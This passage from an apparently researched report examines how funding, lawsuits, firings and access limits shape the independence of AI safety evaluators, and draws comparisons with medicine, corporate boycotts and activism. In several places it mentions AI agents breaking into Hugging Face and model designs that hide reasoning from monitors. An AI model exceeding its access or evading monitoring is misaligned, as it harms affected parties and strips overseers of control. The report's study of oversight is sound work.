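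Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have also supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates his stake in Anthropic at 0.8–2.5% of the company, worth $3–9 billion in January 2026, and says he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. These figures are unverified. Moving shares into a nonprofit would stop Moskovitz from profiting personally from them, but the money available for grants would still depend on Anthropic's value.

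Future donations could bring Anthropic and Coefficient Giving closer. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism but are still publicly linked to it. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes the foundation as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for their giving. Berger, the foundation's CEO, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." At the Asterisk event, Berger predicted that new donors would defer to organisations like his well under half the time.

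SaferAI, which rates developers' safety frameworks, has similar ties. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, as its main funder. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include its rating methods. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7.

### What sponsorship does in other fields

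The best measurements of how findings differ by funder come from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also matched their results less closely.

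The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment, so poor technique did not explain the gap. A sponsor can also bias the evidence before a study, by choosing a weak rival treatment for comparison, or afterward, by leaving disappointing results unpublished. An AI evaluator could likewise run every test correctly and still make a developer look better than it should by choosing easy tests. But the review compared existing studies rather than assigning sponsors at random, so some of the gap may exist because companies pay to test the products most likely to work.

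Corporate donations can also influence which nonprofits comment on proposed regulations. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand and colleagues (2021) linked records of gifts from large American companies' foundations to public comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Soon after receiving a gift, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on a rule that the donor had also commented on. Its comments were also more similar to the donor's than other nonprofits' comments were. The regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to a company's comments when the company's grantees had commented too.

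A company can get this result without changing anybody's mind. It can pay for nonprofits that already agree with it to be heard, and regulators who do not know about the gift may think that independent groups support the company. An AI developer could do the same by funding sincere researchers who think its main risks are manageable.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined AI faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and found that most of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They argued that both industries used such funding to look responsible, steer research questions and find sympathetic academics.

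There are serious objections to the comparison with tobacco. Tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on evidence that their product killed people, whereas technology companies have long funded computer science because they use the results. Abdalla and Abdalla also measured how common the funding was and did not test whether funded academics reached different conclusions, so their study is much weaker evidence of bias than the Cochrane review. It does suggest that anyone trying to compare funded and unfunded AI researchers in a similar way would have trouble finding enough researchers without company money.

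### What each safeguard leaves in place

METR refuses company payments, so no developer can punish it by withholding a fee. It also rejects donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it still depends on developers for free tokens and access, and it shares a research centre with some developers' staff. Early investors' money can also reach METR, because it accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. Refusing employees' donations will cost METR more as those employees come to hold more of the money available for AI safety.

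Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, says that Apollo generally asks for fair market payment for its work, as evaluators do in established industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. These rules weaken the incentive to reach a particular finding and make Apollo less dependent on philanthropists, though it may still want the developer to hire it again.

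Having several donors protects an organisation if one of them leaves or disapproves. Coefficient Giving says many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to encourage this. It admits it has blind spots and was slow to expand its technical grants. But having more donors helps less if their wealth comes from the same place. For example, ten Anthropic shareholders could disagree about a grant, but they would all lose money if Anthropic's shares fell.

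Published independence policies remove a dependence only if they prohibit it. Otherwise, they let readers judge it. The AEF-1 standard includes questions about conflicts of interest, and METR has disclosed that people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. Readers can take those relationships into account but can't tell whether they softened the evaluation's wording.

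Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them between companies after a set period, so a developer could no longer reward a friendly assessor with another contract. But if contributions were voluntary, the companies could still cut off the money together, and each would still control access to its own models.

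A levy set by law would stop developers from withdrawing their funding. After Enron, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and funded it through fees on listed companies, though those companies still hire their own auditors. Developers could still lobby over the size and purpose of an AI levy, and it would not give anyone access to their systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power would require laws that make outside evaluation compulsory and specify how extensive it must be.

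### The charge of capture

Berger defends philanthropy mainly for its speed. He told Smith that government would not move as fast and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, so he thinks donors should pay for technical expertise now and regulators can hire the experts later. Redwood's part in investigating the Hugging Face breach is a good example. Berger says the group would not exist without philanthropy, and it had people ready when OpenAI needed investigators.

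Critics worry about which groups philanthropy leaves unfunded. A donor can fund groups that suggest improvements to safeguards and pass over those that might conclude a company should stop. This can lead to capture, in which outsiders come to serve the company they are meant to check, even if nobody lies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that in May 2026 Coefficient Giving described plans to find gaps in the field, recruit founders and start new organisations to fill them. If so, the largest funder increasingly decides which watchdogs exist. The essay also cites the founder of Coordinal Research, who, after Coefficient Giving declined his $1 million request, wrote that the field had "effectively one big funder". He has an obvious grievance, and a funder may reject a proposal because it is weak.

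Reich's objection is more basic. He regards large-scale philanthropy as private power over public matters, which deserves scrutiny even when the donor means well, and he thinks successful experiments should seek approval from elected governments. Berger replied that this leaves too little room for people to act on their own idea of the good. They disagree less about AI, since Berger also expects governments to take over eventually, but they would disagree more if donors kept choosing the evaluators after governments were able to. Coefficient Giving funds Asterisk, the magazine that hosted this debate. Asterisk disclosed the funding and said it kept full editorial control.

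The Hugging Face investigation supports Berger's point about speed, but it reveals little about capture by Anthropic, because the company under investigation was Anthropic's rival. A better test is how people with ties to Anthropic treat Anthropic. SaferAI's three downgrades are evidence against capture, as is METR's publication in March 2026 of several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. However, an evaluator can freely criticise particular flaws and still avoid a conclusion that would threaten the whole business.

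The most direct evidence of pressure on AI evaluators is their own admission that concern about losing developers' cooperation affected both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation. Refusing payment does not remove that pressure. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, though critical, found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. So far, only the incentives and the experience of other industries suggest that donors' shareholdings or the hope of a job have changed an evaluator's findings.

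Researchers could test that inference much as Lundh and colleagues did, by comparing what evaluators with different funding concluded about the same model. Evaluators' AEF-1 disclosures would provide some of the funding information. To learn whether donors screen out unwelcome research, researchers would also need to see rejected proposals, which funders seldom publish.

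## How developers have pushed back

A developer can respond to criticism from outsiders by answering it, ignoring it, or reacting defensively, which means trying to weaken, discredit or shut out the critics. A defensive reaction can target the critics' legal position, money, reputation or access to the company, the employees who deal with them, or the politics around them.

Companies also have ordinary reasons to take steps that resemble pushback, since they have to defend themselves in court, keep trade secrets and argue about proposed laws. Pushback usually differs from ordinary business in how far a step goes beyond its stated purpose and whether the company also answers the criticism.

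| What the step acts on | Ordinary conduct | Defensive reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Seeking evidence that a lawsuit needs | Using a lawsuit to demand papers about unrelated campaigns |
| Money and reputation | Asking who funds a critic while answering the criticism | Treating the source of the money as a reason to ignore the criticism |
| Staff | Punishing a proven leak under clear rules | Punishing employees for raising concerns or for permitted contact with outsiders |
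| Access | Withholding particular secrets and admitting the gap | Cutting access because earlier findings were unwelcome |
| Politics | Arguing about what a bill should require | Spending to drive out lawmakers who propose rules |

### The 2025 subpoenas

In 2025, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and people outside a lawsuit can receive one if they may hold relevant evidence.

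Musk was trying to stop OpenAI's restructuring in court, and Encode had filed a brief partly supporting him. In February 2025 Musk had also bid for control of the company, and he reportedly tried to involve Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in the bid. OpenAI suspected that a competitor was secretly paying for the nonprofits' campaign against the restructuring.

Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to him. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought his to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

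OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests for documents, and Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Most concerned possible links between Encode and Musk, including any role he had in founding it, any donations, and any coordination over OpenAI. Some of these also covered Meta, Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Three requests went well beyond Musk. OpenAI asked for the name of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates, all documents about OpenAI's own governance and structure, and all documents about SB 53, the California transparency bill that Encode was co-sponsoring and that legislators were still debating.

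Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma, and his organisation received an identical one. He said neither he nor the organisation had taken part in Musk's lawsuit. His subpoena covered the Midas Project's funding and everything it held on OpenAI's governance and investors, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner group and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

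OpenAI described this as routine. Kwon said that Encode had involved itself in active litigation and had not fully disclosed its funding, so the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents at first, then negotiate a narrower request. He also said that the process server had phoned Calvin to arrange a time. The Decoder reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who was paying them.

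The groups denied any such backing. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, another critic of OpenAI, told NBC News that she objected because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose and her foundation works in philanthropy. OpenAI also suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, whose chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that their street had once been called Tesla Street.

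OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who had paid for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants in 2015 and stood to gain if the restructuring failed. Mowshowitz, who called the subpoenas "lawfare", did not fault the request about Musk's donations to Encode. The lawsuit is a much weaker explanation for the demand for all documents about SB 53, since asking about Musk's part in the bill would have been enough. Kwon's point about standard drafting is fair, but a small nonprofit has to find a lawyer before it can negotiate.

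The subpoenas burdened the groups whether or not they handed over any documents. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. The Midas Project reportedly had trouble getting insurance afterwards. Johnston thought OpenAI might have meant to overwhelm his group with paperwork just before the attorneys general of California and Delaware ruled on the restructuring. The timing is consistent with both his suspicion and the schedule of Musk's lawsuit, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company chose the recipients or the wording.

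Encode objected to OpenAI's request for its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, the period for gathering evidence had closed by October with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Calvin also said a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in gathering evidence for the Musk case. No public evidence has emerged that Musk was behind Encode or the Midas Project.

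The subpoenas did keep Calvin quiet for a time. He waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling his story, because he did not want to distract from the bill. When he spoke, the story spread widely and drew support from people who usually disagree with safety campaigners. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who is not an ally of theirs, pointed out that the published requests were broader than Kwon had suggested.

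Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the subpoenas publicly, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he agreed Musk was out to get OpenAI and thought the company had a legitimate role in debates about regulation. But he did not want it to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and warned that abuses of power grow out of many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody working at OpenAI knew about the subpoenas, which would explain why so few had objected.

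### Attacks on funders' motives

Politico asked who pays for AI safety advocacy before OpenAI's lawyers did. Its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation had in effect created Horizon in 2022, and Horizon had nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. The three senators leading on AI legislation with then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

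Open Philanthropy had also funded think tanks that advised Congress. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND received over $15 million in 2023, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, became a trustee of Anthropic that September. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board.

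Deborah Raji, who had helped run the repeat audit of face analysis products, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought these ties would lead the fellows to steer Congress towards speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and threats to privacy. They also thought licensing, which several of the foundation's grantees favoured, would protect the largest developers from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on subjects in which their funder had an interest.

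Open Philanthropy replied that it funded many people who did not share its worries and that Horizon chose and placed the fellows itself. A spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most powerful models would fall hardest on large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help smaller rivals. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term risk. But a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised to value ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from the foundation.

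This criticism came from academics and ethics watchdogs, not from a developer defending itself. Some of these critics thought the foundation was too close to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both declined to comment on the criticism. It also pointed to real gaps in disclosure, since a congressman reading a fellow's memo could not easily tell who had funded it.

Two years later OpenAI, for its own purposes, made a similar complaint about undisclosed money. The academics had feared that hidden funders were helping the big AI companies, while OpenAI feared they were helping its rivals. Who funds a group does not determine whether the group is right. Encode's claim that the nonprofit should control OpenAI, for example, would be just as strong or weak whoever funded Encode. But knowing the funder helps readers decide how carefully to check a claim, especially when only the claimant can see the evidence.

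Publicity about the Washington network does not seem to have driven away its main funder, Open Philanthropy, which continued to expand its AI safety grants over the next two years. Groups that publish their donors, amounts and conflicts of interest are harder to attack in this way, but they may also expose donors to pressure. The groups subpoenaed in 2025 also worried about this, because with a full list of Encode's funders, OpenAI would have known whom to approach.

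### Political spending

In 2025 technology investors and AI companies began funding Leading the Future, a new super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The Decoder reported that the group had already raised more than $100 million, about half of what Coefficient Giving granted for work on AI risk in almost two years. The group said it opposed a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI deployment and create a patchwork of regulation.

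The super PAC's best-known backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The Decoder presented the super PAC as part of OpenAI's growing political influence, but the connection is looser than that suggests. Lawmakers can infer what a company wants from an executive's donations even if the company pays nothing, though OpenAI can truthfully say that the spending is not its own.

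Late in 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Campaigning against a candidate is a normal part of politics, and AI safety advocates also support politicians who agree with them. The concern is that legislators who see a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decide an AI bill is not worth the trouble, regardless of its merits.

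Spending of this kind can also affect voluntary safety norms, because companies that expect no regulation have less reason to listen to outsiders. In February 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, responded to the super PAC by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Advocates of regulation gained a wealthy ally, but they also looked more dependent on one developer's money.

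### Google and Timnit Gebru

In the best-known earlier case, Google parted with one of its own researchers, Timnit Gebru. She had co-written the Gender Shades audit before leading Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They argued that ever-larger language models did serious environmental harm, absorbed prejudice from their training text, and produced fluent writing that people could mistake for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

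Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In December 2020 Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said Gebru had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. A company may reasonably check what its staff publish, but Gebru's colleagues said Google often approved papers at short notice, and authors can usually add a missing reference. Google also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues to stop working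 on its diversity programmes because she thought they made no difference.

The reaction was probably far larger than the paper alone would have drawn. More than 2,600 Google employees and over 4,000 other people signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some employees to doubt their place at the company, but he did not say that Google had been wrong to part with her. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

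Bender, Gebru and their co-authors published the paper the following month, and it became one of the most widely discussed critiques of language models. Gebru later founded an independent research institute with $3.7 million from foundations. Google lost both leaders of a team that could have influenced its products from within. The protest made Gebru's arguments widely known but did not give her successors any more power over product launches.

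### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The news became public that month. All three had worked on the 2025 paper about monitoring models' reasoning, and Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the months before the researchers lost their jobs. During the summer, staff at AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

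By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too was worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate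 meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

The researchers say OpenAI gave them no written reasons, and their accounts of the spoken reasons differ. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026) that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email.

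According to Financial Express, Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to its recruiting inbox, and that she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the inbox was mixed in with her own on her phone. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what OpenAI thought Wang had done wrong.

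All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They and Greenblatt also deny being the source for The Information. Korbak and Balesni think OpenAI fired them for their safety work, and Korbak pointed in particular to his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, it said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in public. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also said each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said it normally keeps employment matters private, and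 it has not described the violations.

Both sides agree that the researchers worked with outside safety groups as part of their jobs, and that at least Korbak and Balesni used disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this, though it says the messages were not its only reason for the firings. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Both sides also say that OpenAI should let in outside assessors and keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring.

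The central facts remain unknown: what information OpenAI believes the three mishandled, who received it, and what the wider breach of trust was. The disappearing messages make these facts harder to establish, because they removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or counted against them. It is also uncertain how clear the rules were. The researchers wrote in their open letter that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself. The written rules from September, and any record of the permission Balesni says he received, would help show whether the three had broken a known rule.

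OpenAI did have secrets to protect, since the design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms had been arrested only weeks earlier. A company facing such threats might search hard for a leak regardless of its staff's views on safety. But two episodes from 2024 make people doubt OpenAI's explanations, though neither shows what happened in 2026. In April 2024, the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that in July, whistleblowers asked the US financial regulator to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements.

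The dismissals drew more attention to the researchers' concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Citing the New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives had reportedly replied that tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

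The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly, and no court or regulator is known to have made a finding about the dismissals.

The effect on other staff is hard to measure. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but frightened employees would be unlikely to say it publicly themselves. He and the other two asked OpenAI to set out exactly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help the company, because it could punish a real leak without making other employees worry that they might be punished too.

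### Limits on access

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It did not, and METR was one of the four organisations with which it announced agreements in November. But a company can also keep outsiders at a distance without ending the relationship.

People familiar with the Hugging Face investigation told the Wall Street Journal that the scope of METR's work had caused friction inside OpenAI. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice-president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

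OpenAI is not unusual in treating model designs as secret. When Anthropic announced in October that METR's staff would have "employee-like access", it told employees to share information freely except in certain categories, including model architectures. But the three researchers were worried about design too, because it can determine whether anyone can follow a model's reasoning. If every developer excludes architecture, evaluators may be able to report that a model has become harder to monitor but not whether the company chose a design that caused this.

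After the Hugging Face breach, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman with concerns about reported steps by OpenAI to limit independent accountability, and asked for records (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). A refusal of access is more suspicious when it follows a critical finding, or when friendlier evaluators get access that a critical one is denied. OpenAI's record with METR is fairly good on the first test, since it invited the investigators back after they complained of gaps and then signed a new agreement with METR after an embarrassing report. The second test is harder to apply because OpenAI has negotiated different terms with each of its assessors.

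## When outside influence works and when it backfires

AI developers have adopted some outsiders' proposals, weakened others and occasionally become hostile to the people who made them. The AI cases alone are not enough to explain why the responses differed, because there are few developers and several pressures usually acted on them at once. Researchers have studied similar questions among drug companies, consumer brands, universities and governments, often with much larger samples. None of these studies measured an internal safety norm, but their results suggest conditions that help outsiders succeed.

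### Divided managers at German drug companies

In the early 1980s, German drug companies were among the leaders in genetic engineering. Environmentalists, church groups and feminists then campaigned against the technology, and by the early 1990s some of the largest companies had idle or delayed plants. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) examines six companies that made up about 80% of the research-intensive part of the industry, using 295 newspaper articles and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. It covers 1980 to 1990, before a federal law on biotechnology took effect, so it shows what the campaign did without legislation.

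Almost all executives rejected the campaigners' arguments, in public and in private. Consumers kept buying genetically engineered medicines, and labour leaders saw the activists as a threat to jobs. But the campaign weakened the managers who favoured biotechnology. An executive who championed it risked looking embattled to colleagues, and some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on. Managers from other divisions, such as chemicals, could cite the public opposition to argue that the money should go to their divisions instead.

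The activists also delayed building permits with formal objections and lawsuits, which made biotechnology a riskier investment. One drug executive estimated that launching a product a year late cut its total return by 30%, while going 50% over budget on development cut it by only 10%.

Companies reacted differently. Hoechst was a diversified chemical company near Frankfurt, where protest networks were strong. It waited at least four years for approval of a plant, and in 1988 its board decided to make future biotechnology investments abroad. Boehringer Mannheim, which concentrated on medicines, got approval within a few months to expand its plant in conservative Bavaria. Its managers thought biotechnology was essential to the company's future, so they did not weigh it against chemicals.

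Weber and colleagues studied only six companies and relied mainly on qualitative evidence, so they could not give a single figure for the campaign's effect. The diversified companies faced both more protest and more internal division, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Schering's history helps a little to separate them. The company was based in Berlin, a centre of the protests, and mostly avoided commercial biotechnology in the late 1980s. New managers then made medicines its core business, and in 1990 it bought two American biotechnology companies, although the local opposition continued.

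OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the specialist drug companies, since advanced AI is their main business and their managers have no equivalent of a chemicals division to invest in instead. Google is more like Hoechst, because it could give up Project Maven, its Pentagon contract, without losing much of its business. The German campaign also hindered a technology without making anyone's use of it safer, and several companies moved the work to other countries. An AI developer under pressure over a public release could similarly keep using the model internally, where outsiders see less.

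### Image repair after boycotts

A company can also respond to criticism by talking about something else. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) studied 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted each company's press releases about its good works, such as disaster relief or environmental programmes, in the six months before and after the boycott was announced. They then compared each company with one that was not facing the boycott but was similar in size, reputation and number of earlier such press releases.

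The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.42 press releases to 3.37, while the comparison companies issued slightly fewer than before. In the statistical model, the boycotted companies' rate of press releases rose by more than half relative to the others. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate. None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott, and they did not announce larger donations than the earlier ones. McDonnell and King concluded that companies were trying to dilute the bad publicity without lending credence to the activists' complaint.

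The study measured what companies said, so it cannot show whether they changed the practice that activists objected to. It does suggest judging an AI developer's response by whether it addresses the complaint. OpenAI's embedded assessments do, since they examine the training and monitoring of its models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The OpenAI Foundation's grants to nonprofits in December 2025 did not address campaigners' complaints about the restructuring, though a rich foundation has reasons to give money away other than responding to critics.

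A good image can also attract criticism. King and McDonnell (2015, *Good Firms, Good Targets*) studied data on corporate boycotts and found that companies that cultivated a reputation for social responsibility were more likely to become targets. People expect more of such companies and notice when they fall short. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause made news partly because it had made the pledge so prominently.

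### Reports and committees that give activists a way in

Steps a company takes to protect its image may still make the company easier to influence later. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. They counted two kinds of challenge: boycotts, and proposals on social issues that activist shareholders submitted for a vote at annual meetings. Only four of the 1,181 such proposals at the 250 largest companies won a majority between 2006 and 2014. But a company can fight a proposal, allow a vote on it or agree to the request, and the researchers used these choices to measure how receptive the company was.

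Companies that faced more challenges were more likely to start publishing a social responsibility report or to set up a board committee on the subject. Each extra challenge in the previous year raised the odds of starting a report by about 16% and of creating a committee by about 26%. The researchers then matched 121 companies that had taken one of these steps with 121 that had been about equally likely to but had not.

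Over the following year, receptivity rose by 0.232, or about half a standard deviation, among companies with a new report or committee relative to the others. A gap of similar size remained four years after adoption. Much of the gap arose because the other companies became less receptive, so the new measures may have done more to prevent a decline in receptivity than to increase it.

McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a report gives outsiders information they can use to hold a company to its word, while a committee makes somebody inside responsible for the issue. Even a step taken for show could then have real effects, contrary to what decoupling theory predicts. However, although the companies became more receptive to activists, their social responsibility ratings did not rise as well, so the study did not show that they behaved better.

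Companies sometimes change a practice even after shareholders reject a proposal to change it. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a 2011 resolution asking McDonald's to replace its foam cups. Shareholders rejected it, but it won enough votes to get the company's attention, and McDonald's began using paper cups in its American restaurants within two years.

Frontier safety policies and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could work in the same way. If Transluce has a dispute over access, for example, it can take the matter to the committee. But Anthropic's written policy gave outsiders no power to stop the company from dropping its pledge to pause.

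Openness can also attract more activism. In the same data, receptive companies faced an average of 0.08 boycotts and 0.63 shareholder proposals a year, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for companies that were neither receptive nor resistant. Resistant companies faced the most, at 0.22 and 1.46. Some of the difference arises because the neutral companies were smaller and got less press, but McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) also argue in *Taking Aim* that activists prefer targets at either extreme. Evaluators could criticise OpenAI's access terms in detail because OpenAI had agreed to some. A developer that admits no evaluators has no terms to criticise, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to admit any.

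### Disruption against evidence

Campaigners usually want a change to spread beyond the organisation they are pressing. *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (Briscoe, Gupta and Anner, 2016) examines how this happened in a nine-month campaign in 2009. The clothing maker Russell Athletic had closed a factory in Honduras after an attempt to unionise its 1,300 workers. United Students Against Sweatshops, an American student group, urged universities to stop doing business with Russell until it reopened the factory.

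The students began with protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few of the targeted universities. Administrators elsewhere did not follow, because they thought a university should not give in to intimidation. The students then brought workers from the closed factory to campuses to describe how Russell had treated them. Universities that nobody had targeted began to join, more than 75 pledged to cut ties with Russell, and the company conceded within a year.

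Briscoe and colleagues concluded that disruption draws attention to an issue, while evidence persuades people. They compared targeted and untargeted universities and interviewed administrators at both, so their explanation does not rest only on the order of events. But they studied a single campaign, and the workers' tour began after the issue was well known and some universities had acted. The tour might have achieved much less without the sit-ins, and Briscoe and colleagues accept that early protests can make later persuasion easier.

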